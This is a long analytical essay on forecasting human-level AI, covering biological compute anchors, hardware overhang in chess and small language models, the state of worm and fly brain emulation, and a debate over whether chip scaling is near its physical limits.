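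Evolution arrived at a newborn's starting point through a long search. Babies may be born with some idea of what a face looks like, a feel for the structure of language and an expectation that objects have edges. Evolution passed all this on in a genome of 750 megabytes, which also has to describe the rest of the body, so what babies start with cannot contain much information. But a small amount of information can take a lot of searching to find. A password of twelve random letters takes up twelve bytes, and someone guessing it may need 10¹⁷ attempts.

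### The cost of training compared with the cost of running

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, compares brains with AI systems by the ratio of the computation for training to the computation for a year of work. For a person the ratio is about 20, since it takes 20 years to raise a competent 20-year-old engineer. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had suggested that the ratio for AI might be "several hundred million", which Byrnes thinks was an extrapolation from language models. The ratio for brains is about seven orders of magnitude lower than Karnofsky's figure.

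The difference has a large effect on claim 4. A thousand machines, each just able to run a human-level program at human speed, could train the program in about a week if the ratio is 20 and the training divides evenly among them. They would need 300,000 years if the ratio is 300 million.

Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap and mostly attributes it to different algorithms. He mentions one proposal, which he credits to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI. The rules engineers use to balance a network's size against its training imply that a network as large as the brain should learn for millions of years. Early humans died long before that, so evolution could only produce brains that learn for a few decades. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it explains most of the gap. He does not think the brain's memory is large enough for the argument to work, and people's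 skills tend to level off with practice, which would be surprising if their brains had barely started learning. The rules also come from a type of network that probably learns quite differently from the cortex.

Part of the gap depends on where the counting starts. If evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP counts as part of training a human brain, the ratio for people is about 3 × 10¹⁸, far higher than the ratio for AI. Neither way of counting exactly fits an engineer's situation. Engineers don't have a newborn's brain to start from, as the childhood figure assumes, but they also don't have to start from a few loosely connected nerve cells, as the evolutionary figure assumes.

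### Repeating evolution

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first nervous systems appeared by the computation going on in them at any moment. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. She took the tiny worms called nematodes as typical of the animals alive in that time, with about 10²¹ of them at once:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

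(Alexander's review gives the figure as 10⁴⁵, but Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹.) Leaving out larger animals matters less than one might expect. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, less than the worms' 10²⁵, and there were no people for nearly all of those 600 million years.

Engineers could probably search more efficiently than evolution did. The number of animals alive depended on how many the environment could feed, and a search designed to save computation would use far fewer. Natural selection is also noisy, since a clever animal may die young by accident. AlphaStar provides some evidence that engineers can do better. Its training used less computation than a single second of evolution, so if engineers searched no more efficiently than evolution did, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra estimated a probability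 of about 90 per cent that the computation in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough.

The figure may also be too low, because it includes nervous systems but not their environment. Evolving intelligence in a computer would also require simulating the food, the predators and the weather. Nuño Sempere raised this objection in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). Another essay, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, argues that the figure may be vastly too low to serve as an upper bound, which is how Cotra uses it. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to extend Sempere's objection in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* but found it hard to make progress.

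Cotra generally expected an environment to take much less computation than the model that learns in it. This is plausible for a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but much less plausible for a worm that uses 10⁴, which is too little to simulate much of the soil around it. But a worm's simulated surroundings may not need much detail to select for better worms, and nobody knows how much they need.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Alexander's review

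Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. According to Astral Codex Ten, he did not trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 and many people could in 1920, but nobody could have predicted this change from a trend in the efficiency of earlier machines. He also expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because if existing methods would not produce it until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

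The anchor he did offer was loose. According to *Bio Anchors*, an earlier summary of the debate, he thought that Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring training, and that the right figure for training lay between those for evolution and a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs by blind chance, while a child learns as much as possible from each experience, and he expected new methods to move AI towards the child's end of the range. On Cotra's unadjusted figures, that range runs from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is too wide to predict a date from.

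Cotra's own forecast put AGI around the 2050s. By 2026 that looked too late to Alexander, who places most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Using an analysis that John Crox published in 2025, he traced most of the error to the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computation adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had expected 3.6-fold. Computation itself grew a little faster than they had assumed, coincidentally also 3.6-fold a year. But algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and the forecast had allowed for only 1.3 times. Cotra had based the 1.3 figure mainly on one study of image classifiers, and had said she spent less time on it than on any other part of the model.

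Over five years, growth of 3.6-fold a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, and growth of 10.7-fold a year multiplies it by about 140,000. If training did become three times as efficient every year, the 2025 run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is ten times Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor and about a hundredth of her median for the short horizon. If growth continued at the same rate, effective compute would reach her medium-horizon median around the end of 2030. Crox got a similar date for AGI, 2030, when he put the new growth rates into Davidson's model.

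Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra was mostly right to expect smooth, measurable progress, that the new approach Yudkowsky predicted has not appeared, and that he was still right to expect AGI before 2050. The first two points seem fair. The last is a forecast, since there is not yet a system that people agree is AGI.

The review does much less to answer Yudkowsky's distrust of the anchors. Cotra's model combines a forecast of how much effective compute will be available with an estimate of how much an AGI requires. Six years of data can test the forecast, but the estimate can't be tested until there is a system that people agree is an AGI. Alexander finds that the anchors fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go, which is weak evidence. He also notes that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a model with only the medium horizon would give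 nearly the same dates. He leaves open whether the method worked or Cotra was lucky.

His argument against the shortest horizon also conflates two measures. Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a system learns from, while the evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks a finished system can complete. He argues that the shortest horizon is ruled out because, by METR's measure, AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds or hours without being AGI. But a model that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with a horizon of about a second, may still complete a task that takes a person hours. If anything, that result supports the short horizon, since it suggests that skills learned from short examples carry over to long tasks.

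Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, uses the anchors more modestly, to limit the range of reasonable views on when transformative AI will arrive. He agrees that nobody is likely to build it the way the model describes, by brute trial and error on very long tasks. He adds that developers need more than computation. They also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the system an enormous number of tries at the tasks that matter, which may be prohibitively difficult. But on Cotra's projections, a training run by 2100 could include as many computations as all animals in history have done, and Karnofsky would be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He put the probability that it will have arrived at about two in three.

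### Was evolution lucky?

Karnofsky's reasoning about 2100 assumes that repeating evolution's computation would probably repeat its result. Evolution produced human intelligence with that much computation, but that may have taken extraordinary luck. The intractability theorem of van Rooij and colleagues doesn't show whether it did, because the theorem concerns all possible distributions of behaviour, not specifically the one that evolved.

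Shulman and Bostrom's *How hard is artificial intelligence?* (2012) explains why our existence is poor evidence that intelligence evolved without luck. Anyone who wonders how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. In an example from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), observers would see the same thing whether intelligence evolves on one Earth-like planet in 10 or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, meaning that evidence can only come from cases where someone is there to see it.

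This difference affects how much computation an engineer would need to repeat the search. If one planet in 10 succeeds, the engineer should expect to need about ten attempts, or 10⁴² FLOP at Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ per attempt. If one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ succeeds, the expected total is 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP, which is more than any computer could ever perform.

Convergent evolution, in which separate branches of life arrive at similar abilities, limits how much luck the evolution of intelligence can have required. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all fairly intelligent. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably something like a flatworm. Octopuses are not our ancestors, so we would exist whether or not they had become intelligent, and the selection effect does not apply to them. If getting from a worm to an animal that solves problems took extraordinary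 luck, it should not have happened several times on one planet.

This evidence covers only part of the evolution of human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited their nerve cells from a common ancestor, so the origin of nervous systems could still have been a fluke. That may not matter much for AI, because engineers already have electronic parts and do not need to evolve cells. Octopuses and crows also do not show that the last step from clever animals to people was easy. That step includes most of the difference between a crow's intelligence and a human's, and only one surviving species has completed it.

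Shulman and Bostrom also use evidence from timing, which has some bearing on the last stretch. Some steps may be so improbable that they would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where such a step happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the time available. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. If the step from the common ancestor of people and chimpanzees to people had been this improbable, it should have taken around half a billion years on average on the planets where it happened in time. It took about seven million years, and the chance of it happening so early would be less than 1 per cent. This is evidence against extreme luck in the last stretch, but it is only one case, and the choice of starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Counting from the first clever mammals, tens of millions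 of years earlier, raises the chance to several per cent.

The strength of the objection also depends on how people should reason from their own existence. On one view, they should favour theories on which more observers exist. We are then much more likely to live in a universe where intelligence evolves easily, and the worry about luck disappears. Many philosophers reject this view because it seems to favour theories with huge populations regardless of the astronomical evidence. On the rival view, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Our existence is then only weak evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so the argument has to rest on convergent evolution and timing. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection is wholly or moderately defused, depending on which view is right, though other challenges to the evolutionary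 argument remain.

If they are right, evolution's success is decent evidence that a search of about that size, in a world as rich as the real one, can find human-level intelligence. The 2025 run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is smaller than that search by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴, so this evidence alone offers little support for claim 4. The better reason for optimism is that engineers can learn from working brains, whereas evolution had no finished brain to copy. Language models train on human writing, which contains many of the results of evolution's search and of several thousand years of human thought. Nobody has measured how much of the search this makes unnecessary.

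## Testing the argument on cases whose answer is known

Nobody can yet check whether a particular computer is sufficient for human-level intelligence, because there is no program that everyone agrees has it. The check is possible for some smaller abilities, such as playing chess. Chess programs now beat every human player, so one can slow a modern program until it only just matches a world champion, then look up which old computers could run it at that speed. Language models allow a similar comparison. Researchers can use worms and flies to test a different part of the argument, since these animals have small, working brains that ordinary computers should be fast enough to simulate.

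### Chess on the PCs of the 1990s

In 1997 the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips, and it examined 200 million positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Chess*. No PC program of the time played as well, so a supercomputer seemed necessary to beat Kasparov.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a writer who posts as hippke tested this idea with Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. Stockfish chooses a move by looking ahead through possible continuations and scoring the resulting positions, so limiting the number of positions has much the same effect as using a slower processor. Hippke ran about 10,000 matches between Stockfish, slowed-down versions of it and older programs to get an Elo rating (the standard measure of chess strength) for each speed. Hippke then used old benchmarks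 to convert each speed to instructions per second and match it to the processors of a particular year.

Stockfish's rating fell to Kasparov's, about 2850, at 68 million instructions per second. The 486-DX4, a 100 MHz PC processor from 1994, runs 70 million. On this estimate, a desktop computer on sale three years before Deep Blue's victory was fast enough to play at Kasparov's level. Hippke put the error in the computing estimates at perhaps 20 per cent, and certainly less than 50. That error is small compared with the advantage of the modern program, which needed only a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation older programs used to do the same work.

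A year later hippke redid the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), this time using direct measurements of how fast Stockfish runs on old PCs. The starting point was a 2.4 GHz processor, on which Stockfish examines 777,000 positions a second. At 22.5 seconds a move, it examines 17.5 million positions per move and has a rating of 3302. Hippke then repeatedly halved the computation and played each version against the next.

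| Positions examined per move | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 8,500 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The new results led hippke to conclude that a PC could have matched Kasparov in 1997, not 1994, and hippke considered this date closer to the truth. The programs people actually ran on PCs did not reach that level until about 2006.

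Going by the published numbers, PCs may have been fast enough for a rating of 2850 before 1997. That rating falls between two rows of the table, at roughly 83,000 positions per move, or 3,700 a second at 22.5 seconds a move. The same article's benchmarks include a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 that examines 6,200 positions a second. Hippke warns that matching speeds to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few, so it is safest to conclude that sufficient PCs appeared in the mid-1990s, around ten years before a program that could use them that well.

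Neither experiment reproduced an old PC completely. Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which a 486 could in principle have used but which *Measuring hardware overhang* says was almost unheard of at the time. The ratings also come from games between programs, and equating them with a human champion's rating is an assumption. These uncertainties could move the date by some years, but they would have to be much larger to show that a supercomputer was needed, since Deep Blue searched 83,000 positions in less than half a millisecond.

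Someone who said in 1995 that a desktop PC could play like Kasparov with the right program would probably have been correct. They could not have proved it, and every PC program of the day would have seemed to be evidence against the claim. McCarthy believed there was the same kind of hardware overhang for intelligence as a whole.

A better program might run on an even slower machine, but hippke suspects not on a much slower one, because clever programming helps less on very slow machines. In the table, the program loses about 100 points over the first four halvings combined and 335 on the last one alone. Hippke guessed that future programs would never reduce the computation by more than a factor of a thousand.

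The hardware needed also depends on the type of program. Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needs about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on an old PC, and a version with a large network might not run on that PC at all. If human-level intelligence needs chips with a lot of fast memory, the world's older computers may be useless for it, whatever their total FLOP/s.

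Developing Stockfish also took far more computing power than running it. Its developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, in which the program examines a few million positions per move. If each side examined two million positions per move for 40 moves, one game would have taken the 75 MHz Pentium about seven hours, and a thousand games would have taken about ten months. Developers in 1995 could have tested with shorter games, but they could not have tried nearly as many ideas. This history fits well with Moravec's view that faster machines help people find programs, even though the slower machines were enough to run the finished program.

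### A worm with 302 neurons

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of their connections, after 15 years of tracing nerve fibres by hand through electron microscope pictures. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 electrical connections.

By a rough estimate, a simulation should need little computing power. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, the most demanding of the neuron models Carlsmith assessed, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. If the computer also updates each connection 10,000 times a second, using ten operations per update, each connection adds 100,000 operations a second.

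- Neurons: 302 × 1.2 million ≈ 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s
- Connections: 7,600 × 10,000 × 10 ≈ 8 × 10⁸ FLOP/s

The total is about 10⁹ FLOP/s, and the gaming card in Byrnes's forecast does 8.3 × 10¹³. Even if the simulation divided every neuron into a thousand compartments and ran the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in each, the card would be about 200 times faster than necessary. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, agree that modern consumer hardware easily has enough computing power and memory to simulate the worm.

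Like Carlsmith's estimates, the sum leaves out individual molecules, but few of the known gaps in worm models require that much detail to fix, since the models mostly lack data.

An electron microscope shows where two neurons meet, but not how strongly one affects the other, and the worm's wiring map does not mark which connections excite and which inhibit. Researchers think most of the worm's neurons send smoothly varying signals instead of spikes, but they have measured the electrical properties of only a few. Modellers fill the gaps with values from other animals, or adjust the unknown numbers until the output looks right. But many different sets of numbers can produce the same output, so a good fit does not show that the model works the way the worm does.

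A lot of the worm's signalling also bypasses the wiring. Its genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, molecules that can drift between neurons that do not touch. In 2023 researchers activated neurons with light and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring map would predict, partly because of neuropeptides. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that takes neuropeptides into account.

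Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections. All these worms crawl, feed and flee well, so much of the detail may be unimportant, but it is hard to know which parts. The 1986 map combined several worms, and a model that takes its wiring from one animal and its neuron properties from another may miss how the two are balanced within each animal.

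OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that makes basic crawling movements. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons send signals to the body, but the body sends no sensory signals back. BAAIWorm (2024) added this feedback. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, and its worm zigzags towards food in a simulated environment. Its developers used an optimization procedure to set the strengths of the connections so that the simulated activity would match recordings from real worms. Unlike real worms, the model does not learn, sleep or search for a mate.

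Another group trained neural networks to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings of 284 animals, without modeling the underlying biology. The predictions stay accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Extending them to roughly two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if accuracy keeps improving with data at the same rate.

One explanation for the slow progress is that few people have worked on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation of any animal. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed systematically measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments, which is not much for a large science project. So the slow progress does not show that emulation is impossible, or even especially hard. Still, for nearly 40 years people have had a map of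 the worm's wiring, plenty of living worms and, for much of that time, more than enough computing power, without having the program.

### The fruit fly and the one-parameter model

The fruit fly offers better support for the hope that wiring alone will be enough. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The same rough calculation as for the worm gives about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a sixteenth of what the gaming card can do.

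Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model with very few additions. Each neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when it passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the first neuron's predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the second. The only free parameter was a scaling factor for all synapses. The researchers set it so that strong activity in sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80 per cent of the maximum firing in a neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube.

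They then tested the model on feeding and on grooming of the antennae, comparing it with experiments in which researchers recorded, silenced or activated particular neurons in real flies. It was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions. (Zanichelli and colleagues report this figure, and Shiu is one of them. He also owns shares in Eon Systems, a company that has built on the model.)

This result is impressive for a model that gives every neuron the same properties, and it is evidence that much of the brain's program is in its wiring. But the predictions only cover which neurons matter for two well-studied behaviours. The model also leaves out spontaneous activity, electrical connections between neurons, and slower chemical effects. A model could get all 164 predictions right and still be unable to control a fly well enough for it to survive a day.

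### The fly that nobody uploaded

In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds while a simulated brain flickers beside it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered more than 125,000 neurons. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

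*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) describes how the system works. When the virtual fly touches sugar or gets dust on its antennae, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a small, hand-picked set of neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn left" or "groom". A separate model of the body, NeuroMechFly, carries out the instruction, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

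NeuroMechFly already had controllers that could walk and groom before Eon connected a brain to it. Eon simulated none of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn a command to walk into leg movements in a real fly. The article argues that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Eon's technical account was more careful than its announcement. It described some links between brain and body as "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand" and said the work did not prove that structure alone was enough to recover everything a fly does. Andregg told Mindplex, in *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. Even Carboncopies, an organization that supports brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

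Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington replied with *The digital sphinx* (2026), in which they connected a simulated worm nervous system to a simulated fly body. They kept the worm network fixed and trained ordinary artificial networks to translate between it and the legs, and the fly walked. A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain the program for using six of them, and the training must have supplied it. In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, Brunton says people need to be "really careful" in interpreting such work.

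The preprint's referees supported the warning but wanted better controls. Brunton's team had suggested that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's, but they had not tried one. Two referees also pointed out that worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so training might have adapted a real rhythm in the worm's circuits to move the legs. In that case the worm network would have contributed something, and testing a shuffled network would show whether it did.

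The sphinx raises a problem for any model that combines a wiring map with a lot of training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used the complete wiring of the fly's brain as the structure of an artificial network and trained it to move a simulated fly. This is a legitimate way to build a controller, but if a worm's wiring can be trained to do the same job, success at walking is weak evidence that the network works like a fly's brain.

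Better data may settle some of this. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a newer map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body. Earlier maps left this out. Modellers could use the new map to replace some of Eon's hand-picked links with real ones.

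One reader of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* was more hopeful about crude models, arguing that artificial networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and that brains, which evolved in noisier conditions, should be at least as tolerant. Each neuron in a worm has its own job, but in a brain with 100,000 neurons, individual cells may matter much less than the pattern of connections. Another reader replied that rounding errors are mostly independent, so they tend to cancel out, whereas leaving out a whole signalling system shifts every neuron in the same direction. A tiny dose of LSD drastically changes a person's behaviour in this way. The reply seems right about the danger, and current models do omit one such system, the neuropeptides. Only experiments can show how much their absence matters in a fly.

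### Language models on a phone

Progress in algorithms always implies some hardware overhang. If a new program does an old job with a tenth of the computation, machines a tenth as powerful were enough all along.

In April 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. By Microsoft's own measurements, it scored 69 per cent on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, about the same as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-3.5, but GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Phi-3-mini takes up less than two gigabytes when compressed, and Microsoft ran it on an iPhone with a chip that had gone on sale in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. So when ChatGPT was released, phones already on sale had good enough hardware to answer such exam questions about as well as the model running in a data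 centre, but the software to do it did not exist yet.

The comparison between Phi-3-mini and GPT-3.5 holds better for exam questions than for everything GPT-3.5 could do. A small model has room for fewer facts, and Phi-3-mini is noticeably worse at trivia. Phi-3-mini also learned partly from text that larger language models had written, so, as with Stockfish, people needed bigger machines to find the program than to run it.

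Estimates of the general rate of improvement vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold reduction each year. Other estimates go as high as about 60-fold a year. Over three years, the low estimate compounds to about 25-fold and the high one to more than 200,000-fold. The estimates probably differ partly because they measure different things. Matching a level that another model has already reached is easier than reaching it first, because developers can learn from the older model's outputs.

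These are mainly estimates of training compute, so they bear more directly on whether people can find a program (claim 4) than on whether a given machine could run it (claim 3). A model with fewer parameters needs less compute both to train and to run, but a threefold reduction in training compute does not mean that the finished model runs on a third of the hardware.

The savings also depend heavily on scale, and are much greater for large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared newer methods with the LSTM, the standard type of network for language before the Transformer. For models as good as a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the improvements together cut the training computation needed by a factor of only about eight. At 10¹⁶ FLOP the saving may be 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over the same period. At the computing budgets of 2023,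 the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for 72 per cent of the total improvement, measured in powers of ten, and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

As in the chess results, new methods helped much more on powerful machines than on weak ones. So it would be risky to take a rate of progress from the largest models, extend it backwards and conclude that a computer from the 1980s could run something like them.

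### What carries over to general intelligence

The cases support claim 3 more than claim 4. Chess and language models show that hardware can be sufficient for years before anyone has a program that works on it, so a failure today is poor evidence that the hardware is insufficient. The worm shows that people can have enough hardware and an existing animal to copy and still lack the program.

But chess and language models are not a random sample of abilities, so they don't show how common overhangs are. We know about their overhangs because somebody eventually found a better program. Where nobody has found one, we can't tell whether a better program exists. Some abilities certainly need a minimum amount of hardware. Hippke's example is that no algorithm would let an Atari drive a car.

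The chess result is better evidence that an overhang exists for general intelligence than of how large it is. An early chess program needed a hundred to a thousand times as much computing power to reach the champion's level as a later one did. Applying that factor to general intelligence requires an early program to start from, and people disagree about whether one exists. Once one does, it would be reasonable to expect later versions to run on much smaller machines, perhaps a hundredth of the size after some years. The factor also doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim about the 286, a machine about a hundred million times slower than the 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that Byrnes considers conservative for the brain.

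A narrow ability can also need little hardware because it is narrow. Stockfish plays chess without any general knowledge of the world, but a general system, like a person, has to keep a great deal of knowledge available while it works on any one task. So even if a small computer were sufficient for each human ability separately, it might not have enough memory for all of them together. Phi-3-mini's weakness at trivia is a mild example of this limit.

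Searching for the program was also easier in chess. A game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so Stockfish's developers could find out overnight whether a change had helped. Cotra would call this a short effective horizon, which language models also have. Researchers who emulate worms have no comparable test, and they do not yet agree on what a successful emulation would have to do. How quickly people can turn sufficient hardware into human-level intelligence probably depends a lot on how many parts of that intelligence can be tested as quickly as chess.

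Copying the worm's 302 neurons is hard because it requires measuring a particular nervous system well enough to reproduce it. Neither Stockfish nor any language model required that. The worm is therefore a weak reason to doubt AI in general, though sceptics sometimes argue that people who can't copy 302 neurons will hardly match 100 billion. It is a much better objection to the idea that, because a brain is small and computers are now fast, all that remains is to copy it.

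## Judging claims that chips are near their limit

The chess experiments show that people can easily underestimate a machine when nobody has the right program for it. Sceptics about AGI often argue that chips are close to the limits of physics, so no machine will ever reach human-level intelligence. Tim Dettmers made a prominent case for this in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025. Dan Fu replied within a week with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu is a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president of Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers.

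Dettmers and Fu have similar expertise. Dettmers developed ways to store models in fewer bits, and Fu worked on FlashAttention, a method for reducing the data that language models move in and out of memory. They agree on most of the engineering but disagree about how much room for improvement is left.

### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers begins with the premise that computation is physical. A chip has to combine pieces of information that are close together and bring in others from further away. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed for combining information, but they help less with moving it, which he says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. His example is caches, the small memories on a processor. They all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have to travel further. On a flat chip, a memory with four times the capacity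 is about twice as wide.

Most of the area of a modern chip is therefore memory. Dettmers says a chip that does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be easy to build, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough to make it useful. He also thinks the Transformer, the type of network behind language models, is already close to the best physical arrangement for the two jobs, so he expects little from new designs.

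Dettmers's second premise is that linear progress takes exponential resources. Suppose each equal improvement in a model takes ten times as much training compute as the last. If chips do ten times as much per dollar by the time of the next step, that step costs no more than the one before. If chips stop improving after a step that costs $1 billion, the next three cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. He thinks AI has just moved from the first situation to the second.

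He dates the change to around 2018, when he says GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, reached their best performance per cost. Since then, he thinks, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, faster memory, and arithmetic with 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He expects better ways of connecting chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He concludes that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remain, which, counted from December 2025, means until the end of 2027 at the latest.

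This would slow progress, but it would not prove that AGI will never happen. Dettmers reaches that stronger conclusion partly by defining a true AGI as one that could do everything people do, including economically meaningful physical work. He expects robots to have limited effects because data from the physical world are too expensive to collect. He adds that factories are already automated and that many of the remaining jobs, such as stitching sleeves to T-shirts, are not worth automating. These claims about data and profits would be just as strong if chips improved forever. They also do not bear on human-level intelligence as defined here, which covers only cognitive tasks.

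Fu seems to have a lower target in mind. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarizes his reply, describes the goal as "generally useful AI" and cites as evidence that models already help people write kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Dettmers would not dispute that AI is useful. He urged listeners to use AI agents or be left behind, according to the notes for The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), on which both appeared.

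### Fu's unused capacity

Fu mainly argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. According to Together AI's report of his figures, leading training runs often achieve only about 20 per cent of the chips' maximum FLOP/s, and systems answering users' requests often achieve less than 10 per cent. Training with 4-bit numbers would get more computation from the same chips. He also calls today's models lagging indicators, because companies trained them on older hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs were in use.

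A competent company can still waste four-fifths of its computing power. In *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*, Trask imagines a company that can train a model in three months for $100 million or in eight months for $10 million. It will often choose the faster option, because being first attracts staff, investors and customers. Low utilization is therefore poor evidence that higher utilization is impossible.

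To see how much all this could add, suppose a company trained its last model on 20,000 H100s, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 20 per cent utilization. It trains the next one for the same length of time on 100,000 Rubin GPUs, in 4-bit arithmetic and at 40 per cent utilization. The cluster sizes and the 40 per cent are illustrative assumptions.

| Change | Gain | Can the company do it again? |
| --- | --- | --- |
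| Utilization from 20 to 40 per cent | 2 | Only up to 100 per cent, a total gain of 5 |
| 8-bit to 4-bit arithmetic | about 2 | Hardly, as few bits remain |
| H100 to Rubin, at the same precision | 4 | Yes, if chips keep improving |
| 20,000 to 100,000 chips | 5 | Yes, while money and electricity last |

The product is 2 × 2 × 4 × 5 = 80, enough for a little over three years of growth at the recent rate of about 3.6-fold a year in training compute. But the gains from utilization and precision, which a company can make only once, multiply to 4, or to 10 with perfect utilization, enough for one to two years. If Dettmers is right that chips have stopped improving, and if companies cannot afford many more of them, Fu's efficiency gains would delay the end of scaling by about as long as Dettmers already allows.

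The factors also interfere with each other. A bigger cluster spends more time passing data between chips, which lowers utilization, and a chip with faster arithmetic is harder to keep busy. In older forum comments, Dettmers said doubling the number of GPUs sometimes doubles the training time.

Fu's figure of 5 per cent utilization for answering requests needs more caution, because these systems, like the brain-sized program on H100s, spend most of their time waiting for memory. The low figure therefore partly illustrates Dettmers's first premise. A company can get closer to the theoretical 20-fold gain from full utilization only by moving less data, for example by serving many users at once.

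Companies have already begun to use up the gain from lower precision. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* describes a model that its Chinese developer released with most of its weights in 4-bit form and the rest in 8-bit. Hoefler (2025), a computer scientist who works on large-scale computing, notes in lecture slides that neurons in the brain's hippocampus can reliably distinguish 24 connection strengths, which is 4.6 bits. If brains need about that much precision, there may be little to gain from going below four bits.

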